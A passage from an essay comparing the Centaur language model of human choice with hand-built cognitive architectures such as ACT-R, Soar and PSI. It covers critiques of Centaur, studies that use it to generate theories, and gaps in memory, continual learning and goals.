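The last result is the most convincing, because a series of key presses contains no information about the task. The order to output J is a weaker test, because Centaur's job is to predict what a participant did, and the rest of the transcript showed participants who clearly weren't pressing J every time. A good predictor should perhaps ignore such an order. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, one outside researcher said the study had shifted the burden of proof without refuting the wider programme.

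The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues got Centaur to recall up to 256 digits and to give reaction times of one millisecond, according to a news story quoted in ArnoldIT's *The human mind in software it is alive* (2025). People can recall about seven digits. ACT-R would fail at both tasks, as a model of human cognition should. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that nothing in Centaur corresponds to the basic limits of human cognition, and that even perfect predictions would not explain anything.

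In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) support this distinction with an experiment. They gave other language models a description of one well-known learning task, without training them on the task. Some matched people's choices about as well as Centaur did. If several systems fit the data equally well, the fit can't show which of them works as a person does. The older architectures have the same problem, as Sloman had said of H-CogAff, but the designers of ACT-R can at least name the mechanism they believe in, and others can look for evidence against it.

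Some evidence now suggests that an opaque model can help find a readable theory. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents invent theories of how people choose between two products, design experiments to distinguish between the theories, and run those experiments on Centaur instead of people. After 25 rounds, they tested the two surviving theories on ten experiments with real participants. According to the better theory, people compare the products' features from most to least reliable and may stop at a large difference. If no feature decides the choice, they weigh all the features together.

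That theory's average squared error was 0.021, against 0.110 and 0.161 for the two textbook theories the process started from. The best theories from a similar process with human participants reached 0.018, but those had been developed on the same ten experiments. Strittmatter had also worked on the critique with Namazova, so the result doesn't come only from Centaur's supporters. However, it comes from a single run on one kind of task, which was close to what Centaur had trained on and gave no feedback between choices. Jagadish and colleagues recommend returning to human participants once the theories start to make similar predictions.

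Centaur therefore weakens but doesn't refute the defence that hand-built architectures had a different aim. A network trained on text and then on people's choices now predicts those choices better than many models designed to explain them. But it doesn't explain the choices itself, and so far researchers have had to extract an explanation from it as a separate, simpler theory.

### Memory, learning and goals in late 2026

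Supporters of cognitive architectures can also argue that language models overtook these architectures in language but lack much of what makes a mind. The supposed gaps cited most often are lasting memory, continual learning and goals of their own.

Widely used assistants can now save information between conversations, and agents can keep notes and search them, so the complaint about memory is out of date for most systems people use. The model alone still doesn't retain information between conversations. Older research, such as ACT-R's account of forgetting, remains useful for deciding what an agent should keep.

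Continual learning is a stronger point in favor of the hand-built architectures. Kotseruba and Tsotsos report Laird's view that a cognitive architecture must change through development and use its knowledge efficiently on new tasks. Widely used language models generally keep the same weights until their developers release another version. They can learn a new task from examples in the prompt, but they don't retain what they learned after the prompt is gone unless other software saves it. Voyager saved its successes as program code, which is closer to what Soar does. When Soar solves an impasse, however, it immediately adds a rule and leaves the other rules intact, while further training of a network can damage what it learned before. Fan and Lan found no modern agent with this whole process.

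Learning from experience gives the hand-built architectures less of an advantage than it seems to. Rosie, a Soar agent, can't learn new grammar from its instructor, and Laird himself found that Soar still lacked broad competence. A language model with fixed weights may therefore start a new job with far more relevant knowledge than a Soar agent could gain from months of experience.

Language models have goals of their own in a limited sense. Claude prefers some activities to others, and the models that Nahum and colleagues tested gave stable ratings of how motivated they were. Training produced these preferences, and they carry over from one session to the next because they are part of the weights. But the models lack anything like PSI's thirst, which grows while the robot is doing something else and eventually makes it stop. Mikeda and Goertzel's design would add needs of this kind to a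 language model, but they haven't yet tested it. It is also unclear how many users would want the result, since somebody who needs a report summarised gains little from an assistant that has to meet its own needs first.
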